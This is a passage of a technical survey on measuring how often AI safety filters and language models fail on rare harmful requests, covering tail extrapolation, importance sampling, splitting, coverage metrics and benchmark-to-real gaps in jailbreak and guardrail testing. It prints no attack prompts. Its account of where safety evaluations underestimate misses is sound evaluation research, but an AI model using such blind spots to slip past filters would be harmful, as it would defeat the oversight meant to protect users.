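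All these calculations still treat the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) write in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that this assumption can make claims "extremely optimistic". Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), considers an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, wants to claim at most one failure in 10,000, and allows some chance that test results are correlated. Clean tests at first raise the assessor's confidence in the claim, but after a certain number, further clean tests lower it. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses should fail about ten times in a million tests. If a million tests produce no failures, the assessor has reason to suspect that the tests are too easy or that the oracle, which judges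 whether each test passed, is missing failures.

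## Estimating or ruling out failures too rare to sample

Random testing becomes impractical when the acceptable miss rate is very low, since showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a miss. Testers can learn more from the same effort if they record how close each test came to a failure, not just whether the filter missed, or if they test mainly where failures are common and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. For some parts of a classifier, they can try to prove that no input in a given region would get through.

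Most of this research concerns language models. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each token at random, using probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful reply. A filter, by contrast, normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its miss rate depends only on which texts it receives. A method that estimates how often one prompt produces a rare reply therefore does not necessarily estimate how often a filter misses harmful text.

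### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query that has drawn only refusals may still have a small chance of drawing a harmful reply. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest one among many more queries. In most of their experiments on misuse, they chose one harmful sentence per topic and used the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to produce it, which works even for a sentence that would almost never appear in a sample.

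Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, Q(1,000) is roughly the highest value and Q(100) roughly the tenth highest. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight-line relationship among the highest scores:

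ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then solve for ψ at a larger n and convert ψ back into a probability.

Suppose that Q(100) is 10^−6 and Q(1,000) is 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and if the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in n. Q(10,000) is then 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and Q(100,000) is 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%. The riskiest query in a test of 1,000 would draw a harmful reply about once in 10,000 attempts, but the riskiest of 100,000 queries is forecast to draw one about once in 60.

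To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

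The forecast depends on later queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries, and on the straight line continuing beyond the data. Suppose one query in 50,000 is of an unusual kind that nearly always draws a harmful reply. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these, in which case the ten highest scores would give no sign that they exist. Jones and colleagues also point out that attackers may change their queries in response to the model, a possibility their experiments did not cover.

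### Testing where failures are common

Importance sampling replaces the real distribution of test items, p, with another distribution, q, in which failures are more common. Each failure then counts in proportion to how much rarer it is in reality than in the test. With k test items, the estimated failure rate is

(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if item xᵢ fails and 0 if it does not. Over many repetitions the estimate averages out to the true rate, provided that q gives some chance to every failure that can occur under p.

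For example, suppose that 0.1% of the forbidden requests sent to a filter are in a language it handles badly. The filter misses 2% of these and none of the others, so its miss rate is 0.002%. A tester who draws 1,000 requests at random will probably see no misses. Another tester draws 500 requests in the difficult language and 500 of the others, and finds 10 misses. Requests in that language are 500 times as common in this test as in reality, so each miss counts as 1/500 of a miss. The estimate is 10 × (1/500) / 1,000, or 0.002%, which is the true rate. A tester sampling at random would need about 500,000 requests to find 10 misses.

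Now suppose the filter also misses one in 10,000 of the other requests, which raises its true miss rate to 0.012%. The 500 tests of those requests have a 95% chance of showing no misses, and the tester then still reports about 0.002%, a sixth of the true rate. If one miss does turn up, its weight is about 2, and the estimate rises to about 0.2%, 17 times the true rate. The method is right on average, but most runs give a figure that is too low, with no sign of the error in their results.

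*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early application of rare-event estimation to language models. It resembles the filter's situation because the inputs were random and the model's response to each input was fixed. The study estimated how often small models with one, two or four layers would rank a chosen token first, using eight kinds of random text. The true probabilities, found by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, lay between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling beat methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or outputs and calculated the tail from it. However, it often returned exactly zero when its search found no input that produced the token.

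An estimate of zero can mean that there are no failures or that the search was too weak to find them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that turns its input into a scrambled code of fixed length, called a SHA-256 hash. Finding an input that produces a particular code is computationally infeasible, but estimating the code's probability is easy because one can treat the output as random.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful replies to one fixed query. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more readily, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For five models and 313 harmful queries, they compared estimates from 1,000 weighted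 replies with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. The estimates generally agreed, and they report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples across their tests.

This comparison left out queries for which the 10,000 ordinary replies included nothing harmful, so it does not check the smallest estimates. For one query, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was five in a trillion, which no feasible number of ordinary samples could confirm. One of 25 harmless-looking rewordings of that query had an estimated chance of 0.15%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about other wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues address this by combining their method with extreme value theory. They estimated the risk of 7,725 reworded queries and used 30% of them to predict the worst risks among the rest. The predictions agreed well with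 the estimates.

Testers can estimate the probabilities of much rarer events if they train the altered copy specifically for each event. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the copy's weights in rounds. Each round makes the event more likely, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original model. They tested the method on 319 events, such as the appearance of a particular word in a short text. These events are less realistic tests than harmful behaviour, but for a single word they could calculate reference probabilities to within about 1%, even near 10^−9. For 60 events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7, they made estimates from 128 samples each, after training on 38,400. On average across the events, 95% of these estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the reference.

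The gain shrinks when an event can happen in many ways. When the event was the appearance of three given words in any order, the method needed fewer samples than ordinary sampling in all five cases, but once Yang and colleagues included the computation used for training, it needed less computation only in the rarest case. They also explain why importance sampling can mislead testers who only check whether a few very large weights dominate the estimate, as is usual. If the copy never produces the event in one of the possible ways, that way contributes no weights, so the observed weights can look well balanced while the estimate is far too low. The tester in the example above who found no misses among the ordinary requests had the same problem.

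### Breaking a rare failure into likelier steps

Splitting estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. If F₁, F₂ and so on up to F_L are events that each contain the next, and the last one is the failure, then

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_L given F_(L−1))

Splitting estimates a rare failure rate by multiplying larger fractions that are easier to measure. A rate of 2 in 100,000, for example, is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2. A tester starts with random items, scores each one by how close it comes to failure and sets a cut that keeps the closest 10%. The tester then makes small random changes to these to produce a new full-sized set, and discards any item that falls below the cut. This repeats until the cut reaches the point of failure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes some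 10 million random tests, but only about 100,000 with splitting.

Older versions of the method require an expert to design the score. Wang and colleagues derive it from labelled examples, by measuring how close an item's internal representation in a neural network lies to those of known failures. They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits by adding random disturbances to each image and measuring how often the classifier's answer changed. A million disturbances per image gave an average true rate of 0.403%. The new method's estimates averaged between 0.402% and 0.403%, while an older version of splitting gave 0.96%. The new method was very accurate here, but ordinary sampling can easily measure a rate of 0.4%, so the experiment does not show how the method performs on rare failures.

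Their second experiment estimated how often users would succeed with a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to produce a forbidden reply. The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but those rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%. Success was also rare in this experiment because of an assumption. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and Wang and colleagues multiplied these rates by an assumed share of attackers among all users, which was as low as one in 1,000.

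There is a further reason to discount the close agreement. The splitting procedure estimates the probability of a stand-in event A, a high score, instead of the probability of a jailbreak T. Wang and colleagues convert one into the other with a correction measured on labelled data:

P(T) = P(A) × P(T given A) / P(A given T)

By Bayes' rule, the fraction on the right equals P(T)/P(A). Anyone who can measure it on labelled data from the target distribution therefore already has an estimate of P(T) from the same data. When Wang and colleagues applied the correction from one style of attack to another, the error rose to about 42%, and it fell to 2.9% only after they remeasured the correction on the new style.

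Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee against large overestimates, which are less dangerous than underestimates. If the estimates at each step are not too high on average, there is at most a 5% chance that the final estimate is more than 20 times the true value. The final estimate will still be far too low if the score doesn't rise towards some kinds of failure, because the procedure's early steps discard the items that would have led to those failures.

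The choice between methods can depend on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the internal activations of small language models. Activations can change by tiny amounts, whereas text changes at least one token at a time, so the search is less likely to end with an estimate of zero. But splitting here samples from a statistical model fitted to the activations, and any mismatch between that model and the real activations biases the estimate. Another method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because it treats parts of the activations as independent when they may not be. Splitting often scored better when the paper penalised both errors about equally, but the other method could score better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily.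 The heavier penalty is more appropriate when a filter's miss rate is reported as evidence of safety.

### Lower bounds that are certain

None of these estimates comes with a proof that the true rate is no higher than reported. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. The probability of one exact reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The method searches for different harmful replies and adds up their probabilities. If a search finds three, with probabilities of 4, 2 and 1 in 10 million, the model's total chance of a harmful reply to that prompt is at least 7 in 10 million. This bound holds no matter how many harmful replies the search missed, as long as the ones it counted were correctly judged harmful.

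Ordinary sampling gives a lower bound of zero on the rate of harmful replies until it finds one, so the search method adds information. Its lower bound can refute a claim that harmful replies are rarer than one in a million, but it can't support that claim, because the search may have missed most of the harmful replies.

### Which methods carry over to a filter

The methods that sample a model's replies don't directly apply to an input filter, which decides before there is a reply. They can cover an output filter if the tester counts a reply as a failure only when it is harmful and the filter lets it through. The result applies to the model and the filter together, for one prompt. The other methods can in principle estimate a filter's misses across many requests.

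| Method | What varied at random in the published tests | What a filter's tester would need |
|---|---|---|
| Tail extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Queries, each with its own chance of a harmful reply | Randomly drawn forbidden requests, and filter scores that follow a regular pattern down to the threshold |
| Importance sampling over replies (Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | Replies to one prompt | An output filter and access to the model's weights |
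| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Input texts | A source of forbidden requests with known probabilities |
| Splitting (Wang and colleagues) | Disturbed images; attack conversations | A way to vary requests that keeps them forbidden, and a score that rises towards every kind of miss |
| Adding up known failures (Nazeri and colleagues) | Replies to one prompt | An output filter and the model's token probabilities |

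The hardest requirement to meet is knowing the probability of each input. Wu and Hilton could calculate it because they had defined the random text themselves, but nobody can calculate how likely the public is to send a particular forbidden request. They suggest generating the inputs with a second language model, since its probabilities are available. A filter's tester could do the same, but the estimate would be the miss rate on that model's requests, not on the public's. Testers who choose which live requests to check, and at what rate, can calculate the weights from those rates.

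Labelling errors also distort the estimate more here than in ordinary sampling. In the two-language example, if the oracle wrongly labelled one permitted request as forbidden, that request would count as a miss with a weight of about 2 and would multiply the estimate by about 100.

### Proving that a region contains no misses

A proof could in principle cover inputs that no one has sampled. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that three classifiers of toxic text would block everything in certain regions. They trained the classifiers themselves, from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier turns a text into a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, which is a point in d-dimensional space. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and a constant b to get z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the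 function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Kezins and colleagues took 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around their points, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ in each dimension. Since σ always rises with z, the lowest score in the box is at the point with the lowest z. To find that point, one takes the lower limit wherever the weight is positive and the upper limit wherever it is negative:

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

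If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the classifier blocks every point in the box. The check is exact and takes one short calculation per dimension.

Suppose a box has two dimensions, with x₁ running from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 1. If the weights are 2 and −1 and b is 0, the worst point is (1, 1), where z is 1 and the score is 0.73, so the box passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.8.

None of the three classifiers passed. Kezins and colleagues tried drawing one box around all the examples and separate boxes around clusters of them, but every arrangement contained a failing point. The result was the same when they lowered the threshold to the lowest score of any toxic text in a test set of 200.

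They also tried a less demanding approach, which fits one or more Gaussian distributions (bell curves in many dimensions) to the toxic examples. If a Gaussian has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then z is normally distributed with mean wᵀμ + b and variance wᵀΣw. This let them calculate coverage, the share of the fitted distribution that scores above the threshold. The table compares coverage with the classifiers' results on the test set of 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts.

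| Classifier | Threshold | Toxic texts blocked | Harmless texts blocked | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 80% |

The higher thresholds for BERT and GPT-2 balance misses against false blocks, and the lower ones are just low enough to block every toxic text in the test set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two thresholds are the same. BERT blocks every toxic text only at a threshold where it also blocks 59 of the 100 harmless texts.

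Coverage does not measure recall. The Llama classifier's coverage is 80%, yet it blocked all 100 toxic texts, which would be almost impossible if it missed 20% of such texts. At their higher thresholds, BERT and GPT-2 blocked nearly the same number of texts as each other, but their coverage differs by 35 percentage points. The coverage figures depend on how well the Gaussian distributions fit the points that real toxic texts produce, and these results suggest the fit is poor.

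A related objection to the box results is that a failing point may not correspond to any text. Suppose the only two examples in the small box above are at (1, 0) and (3, 1). Their scores are 0.88 and 0.99, and every point on the line between them scores at least 0.88. The box still fails at a threshold of 0.8 because of the corner at (1, 1), where there are no examples. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to fit the data more closely, which would solve the problem for two points. With hundreds or thousands of dimensions, even a rotated box can be mostly empty space, and its worst point combines the worst value in every dimension. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot convert a failing point back into text.

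Some of the failures are real. Among the toxic texts used to draw the boxes, some already scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below every threshold in the table. No proof was needed to show that the classifiers miss these texts, because anyone could find the misses by running the classifiers on the examples. Any box drawn around a missed example must contain a failing point, so a single box around all 10,000 texts had no chance of passing. A more informative experiment would draw boxes only around toxic texts that the classifier blocks, and test whether any points between those texts fail.

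A box that passed would be stronger evidence than any number of clean tests of the same region, because it would prove that the classifier gives one verdict throughout a group of inputs, which testers usually have to assume. But the proof would apply only to texts whose points fall inside the box. When Kezins and colleagues checked toxic texts not used to draw the boxes, the single box for Llama-3.1-8B contained only 23% of them, and separate boxes around clusters contained at most 28%. The proof also starts from the list of numbers, after the rest of the network has processed the text, so it cannot rule out that a small change of wording would move a toxic text out of the box.

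## Which inputs the tests cover

If a filter misses nothing in a set of random tests, testers can put an upper limit on its miss rate, but only for the mix of requests they sampled from. They therefore also measure coverage, the share of a defined set of situations that their tests have reached. Coverage depends on what they count as a situation, which can be a line of code, a neuron, a combination of topic and language, or a sentence in the developer's documentation.

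### Coverage of code

Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that run during the tests. Decision coverage is the share of its branches that the tests take, so fully covering an "if" takes one test where the condition is true and one where it is false. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) describes a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which a US aviation standard requires for the most critical aircraft software. When a decision combines several conditions, MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

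The software around a filter might contain the rule "refuse if the input filter or the output filter flags the exchange". Two tests give full decision coverage: one that only the input filter flags, and one that neither flags. Both would pass even if a programmer had forgotten to connect the output filter. MC/DC requires a third test, which only the output filter flags, and that test would expose the mistake.

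Code coverage is useful for the software that routes requests, applies thresholds and splits long texts, but it is almost useless for the classifier itself, because a neural network runs the same code on every input. A harmless greeting can trigger every statement that a forbidden request would. The verdicts differ because of the network's weights, which the code reads as data.

Even in ordinary software, high coverage is weak evidence that a set of tests will find faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes took five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines and randomly drew 31,000 test suites from the developers' tests, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. They measured a suite's effectiveness by the share of planted faults it detected. When they ignored size, suites with more coverage also detected more faults, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that both measures rank the suites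 identically. But larger suites tend to cover more code and detect more faults. Among suites of equal size, the correlation usually fell to a low or moderate level. It fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero for a date and time library, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for a library that handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than statement coverage.

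Researchers disagree about whether to hold test set size fixed. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue against it, although Holmes is a co-author. They cite evidence that small test sets with high coverage and large ones with low coverage are unattainable in practice, so comparing random test sets of equal size is unrealistic. They also review a study of 250 Java projects in which coverage strongly predicted fault detection and size added nothing to the prediction. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, still cite the 2014 result as showing that coverage is a weak proxy for fault detection. This dispute is about how much high coverage should count. Low coverage is easier to interpret, because tests cannot find a fault in code they never run.

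### Coverage of neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a measure designed for neural networks. Each neuron in a network outputs a number for each input, and a neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t on some test) / (all neurons)

*DeepXplore* presents neuron coverage as a much better measure of thorough testing than code coverage, partly because it varies with the network and the inputs. In three networks that read handwritten digits, a full test set of 10,000 images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. Later variants include a version of modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for networks, which Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*.

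The percentage of neurons covered depends heavily on the threshold. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly every neuron. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues measured coverage in language models they had trained to classify text. Correctly classified ordinary texts covered 97% of the neurons in Llama-2 at a threshold of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75. In BERT, they covered every neuron at the lowest threshold. Full coverage by that measure would therefore not show whether the tests included difficult inputs.

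In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They took two algorithms that make small changes to an image until a network gets it wrong, and modified them to also activate more neurons. This produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks, with over 200,000 images. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of errors found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also went with images that looked less natural in 44 of 64 results. They warn against generating tests to maximise coverage, though they do not call the measure useless.

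Earlier studies reported that high-coverage tests found many faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) gives a likely explanation: those studies used methods that searched for errors, which found the faults regardless of coverage.

Ren and colleagues separated the two effects for language models. They began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added slightly altered versions of them. Some alterations fooled the model, and others were noise that left its answer unchanged. The two kinds of alteration differed by only 0.32% in how much they raised coverage, a gap that should have been much larger if coverage tracked errors. One criterion counts neurons whose outputs go outside their usual range. Texts that fooled Llama-2 raised coverage on this criterion from 0.45 to between 0.62 and 0.68, but noise alone raised it by about 0.22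 in models of the same type. Coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new. It did track a test set's diversity in most of the configurations that Ren and colleagues tried, so it could help a tester notice a repetitive set.

Some newer criteria also lack basic properties that a measure of coverage should have. A leading one, NLC, measures how neurons' outputs vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reports that NLC violates monotonicity, the principle in Weyuker's axioms that adding tests cannot make an adequate test set inadequate. For example, when Ren and colleagues added texts that fooled Llama-2, its NLC score fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177, because inputs close to the average reduce the measured variation. A modified version ignores such inputs, but its score depends on the order of the tests.

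Another problem for safety testing is that most neurons respond to features of a text unrelated to harm. Adding harmless prompts to a set of harmful ones should not make a safety test more thorough, but when *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this, the average of five neuron-level measures rose by 21.56% on one benchmark and 43.26% on another.

They propose measuring coverage of concepts instead. Their method runs a chat model on 100 harmful prompts, records the activations in its middle layers and finds the 64 directions in which these vary most. Each direction counts as a concept, and a concept is covered if at least one test prompt's activations lie far enough along it. One of the six coverage measures counts pairs of concepts that appear together in a prompt. On the first benchmark, adding harmless prompts raised the six measures by an average of only 0.76%. Coverage rose steadily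 as the number of harm categories in sets of 100 prompts increased from two to five to ten.

These results are better than those for neurons, but they were inconsistent across models. On the first benchmark, with the model Vicuna, extra ordinary harmful prompts raised four of the six measures more than successful attacks did, although the method is meant to score attacks higher. The directions also come from 100 known harmful prompts, so a new kind of harm may not correspond to any of them. A developer could apply the method to a filter's own activations, but if the filter misses a kind of request because it does not distinguish such requests from harmless text, the coverage measure may miss them too.

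### Coverage of situations

Testers can avoid this problem by defining situations without reference to the network. Suppose a filter's policy covers 10 topics, and users write in 20 languages and send requests through 4 channels, such as typed text and uploaded documents. The testers also want to try 15 alterations, such as misspelling. This gives 12,000 combinations, or cells.

| Goal | Fewest tests |
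|---|---|
| Use every topic, language, alteration and channel at least once | 20 |
| Cover every pair, such as each language with each alteration | 300 |
| Cover every combination of three | 3,000 |
| Test every cell once | 12,000 |
| Bound the miss rate in every cell at 1% | 3,588,000 |

Covering every pair takes at least 300 tests because there are 20 × 15 = 300 pairs of a language and an alteration, and each test can include only one of them. A careful arrangement fits the other 530 pairs into the same 300 tests. If the filter misses every request in one language after one alteration, one of these tests will find the fault. If it misses them only when the topic is weapons, the chance of finding the fault is about 10%, because the set tests that language and alteration with only one of the ten topics.

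Even a test in the right cell may miss a partial fault. If the filter misses a fifth of the requests in a cell, one test there has an 80% chance of being clean. At 95% confidence, a single clean test shows only that the cell's miss rate is at most 95%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 clean tests per cell, or about 3.6 million in all.

One clean test in each of the 12,000 cells supports the claim that the average miss rate across cells is at most 0.025%. But a filter that misses half of the requests in four cells would still have a 6% chance of passing every test.

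Since nobody is likely to write and check 3.6 million forbidden requests, a developer has to choose which claims to test. If the developer runs 299 tests for each topic, spread at random over languages, alterations and channels, and the filter misses none, those 2,990 tests bound the average miss rate for each topic at 1%. The developer could then run another 299 tests on each of the few combinations where a miss would do the most harm. Publishing the number of tests for each combination would let readers see which had none.

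Such a grid contains only the factors its designers thought of. This one omits conversation length, so 3.6 million short requests could fill every cell without testing whether the filter can keep track of a long conversation.

### Coverage of a developer's claims

Testers can also draw situations from a developer's own documents. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) collected safety claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe these models and their test results. Using their method, LEST, they then identified which claims an outsider could check by sending prompts, and which of those an existing benchmark checks.

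Software extracted 178 candidate statements on self-harm, violence and bias, and three researchers judged 56 of them to be claims. Of these, 29 could be tested with prompts. Most of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or tests that an outsider could not repeat. Six concerned a component or configuration apart from the complete system. Claims about a filter alone would belong to this group. When a filtered system refuses a request, buyers may be unable to tell whether the filter or the model refused it.

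Moshood and colleagues then took 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of unsafe requests. For each pair of prompt and claim, they asked whether the model's reply would be evidence about the claim, since a prompt about self-harm may not test every claim about self-harm. Only 17 of the 29 testable claims had at least one relevant prompt. Some of this gap may exist because they kept only prompts that a model should refuse, while many of the claims concern other behaviour. Still, a benchmark can cover a topic without testing the developer's claims about it.

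Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 prompts. Moshood and colleagues then generated 1,836 altered versions, and automatic graders reported 312 cases in which a model that had refused the original complied with an altered version. The researchers confirmed 19 of these cases. They rejected the others mostly because the alteration had changed what the request meant or the reply was not harmful. For nine claims, the benchmark had a relevant prompt and compliance would count as evidence against the claim. The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of these claims.

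How strongly a counterexample contradicts a claim depends on how one reads the claim. Anthropic's system card says that Claude Opus 4.8 declines some questions it could answer, and that this "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues count a reply that listed ethnic slurs as a counterexample. But the card was describing results on a benchmark of questions about social bias, and a reader who takes the sentence as a summary of those results would not see a contradiction. The three researchers agreed only moderately about which claims a failure to refuse could contradict.

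A filter's written policy can serve the same purpose as the system cards. For each clause, testers can write requests that it forbids and similar requests that it permits, then report which clauses have no tests. A neuron-coverage percentage cannot identify these gaps. But Moshood and colleagues count a claim as covered if it has one relevant prompt, so full coverage by that standard would put almost no limit on the miss rate under each clause.

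### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Neither a grid nor a policy lists the kinds of failure that its authors failed to foresee. With random tests, though, the failures already found make it possible to estimate how often new kinds will appear. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It was a way to estimate the chance that the next animal a naturalist catches will belong to a species not yet seen. For a filter, the species are kinds of failure, such as misses in a particular language or misses of a particular type of request. If f₁ kinds have appeared exactly once in n tests, then

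chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ f₁/n

If 2,000 random tests have shown 12 kinds of failure exactly once each, and other kinds more often, the estimated chance that the next test will show a new kind is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. A test picked at random from the 2,000 has exactly this chance of having shown a kind of failure that none of the other 1,999 showed, because 12 of the tests did. The next test is in almost the same position, except that 2,000 tests come before it instead of 1,999.

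A 0.6% chance of finding a new kind on each test means a 45% chance of finding at least one in the next 100 tests. Testers can track this with a discovery curve, which plots the number of kinds found so far against the number of tests. Here the curve would still be rising by about six kinds per 1,000 tests. If it had levelled off, further tests of the same sort would be unlikely to find many new kinds.

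The estimate does not give the number of unseen kinds or how serious they are. A chance of 0.6% could come from 60 kinds that each appear once in 10,000 tests, or from 600 that each appear once in 100,000. The estimate also depends on how testers group failures. If they treat every failed prompt as its own kind, every kind appears once, and the formula just returns the overall failure rate.

The 0.6% is an estimate, not an upper confidence bound. To get a bound, testers can freeze the list of known kinds and run a fresh random sample. If none of 498 new tests turns up a kind missing from the list, the chance that a test will turn up such a kind is at most 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

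Both calculations assume that each test is drawn independently from the same source. Adaptive testing breaks this assumption, because a tester who finds an unusual failure will naturally try something similar. If the tester then finds a second example of each of the 12 kinds of failure seen only once, the estimate drops from 0.6% to zero, although the tester has learned nothing about unseen kinds. If the tester instead avoids every kind already found, those 12 kinds stay at one appearance each and the estimate remains high. A team that mixes random and adaptive tests should therefore apply the formula only to the random ones. Even then, the result predicts only what more random tests would find, and an opponent who searches for failures may find new kinds much faster.

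### Benchmarks and real requests

The prompts in a benchmark may differ from the requests a filter receives in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public collection of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public set of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, using the words in each prompt and using a neural network's representation of the sentences. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 on the word measure and 0.19 on the neural network measure. Between benchmark prompts and real queries, the averages were 0.057 and 0.055.

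Kaur notes that these figures show only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use, which is expected because most chatbot users don't ask for anything forbidden. Judging whether a benchmark suits a claim about misses would require comparing it with the forbidden requests in real traffic. For a claim about deliberate attacks, the comparison should be with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

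Kaur also describes the two benchmarks as partly redundant, but the measurements do not clearly support this. On two measures of distance, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so testing with both would probably cover more than testing with either alone.

A filter may also do well on a benchmark because its developers trained it on the same prompts or similar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, gave the right verdict on 91.0% of the public prompts but 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that filters may have learned the public prompts during training, and recommends judging filters mainly by how well their performance carries over to new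 prompts.

The comparison is uneven, however, because Young's totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that blocks little gets most of the harmless prompts right, which raises its score on the public set. The last two columns below correct for this by showing the share of harmful prompts that each filter blocked, calculated from Young's totals. They give ranges because each filter may have passed none, some or all of the ten new harmless prompts.

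| Filter | Right verdicts, public | Right verdicts, new | Harmful prompts blocked, public | Harmful prompts blocked, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The large drop for Qwen3Guard-8B remains after the correction. The 26-point drop for LlamaGuard-3-8B disappears, because it blocked only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. A small gap therefore doesn't by itself show that a filter works well. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, but it blocked about the same share of new harmful prompts as the larger Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B and passed only 65.7% of all harmless prompts, compared with 88.0% for the larger model. These results weaken Young's suggestion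 that the smaller model may be a better choice against new attacks.

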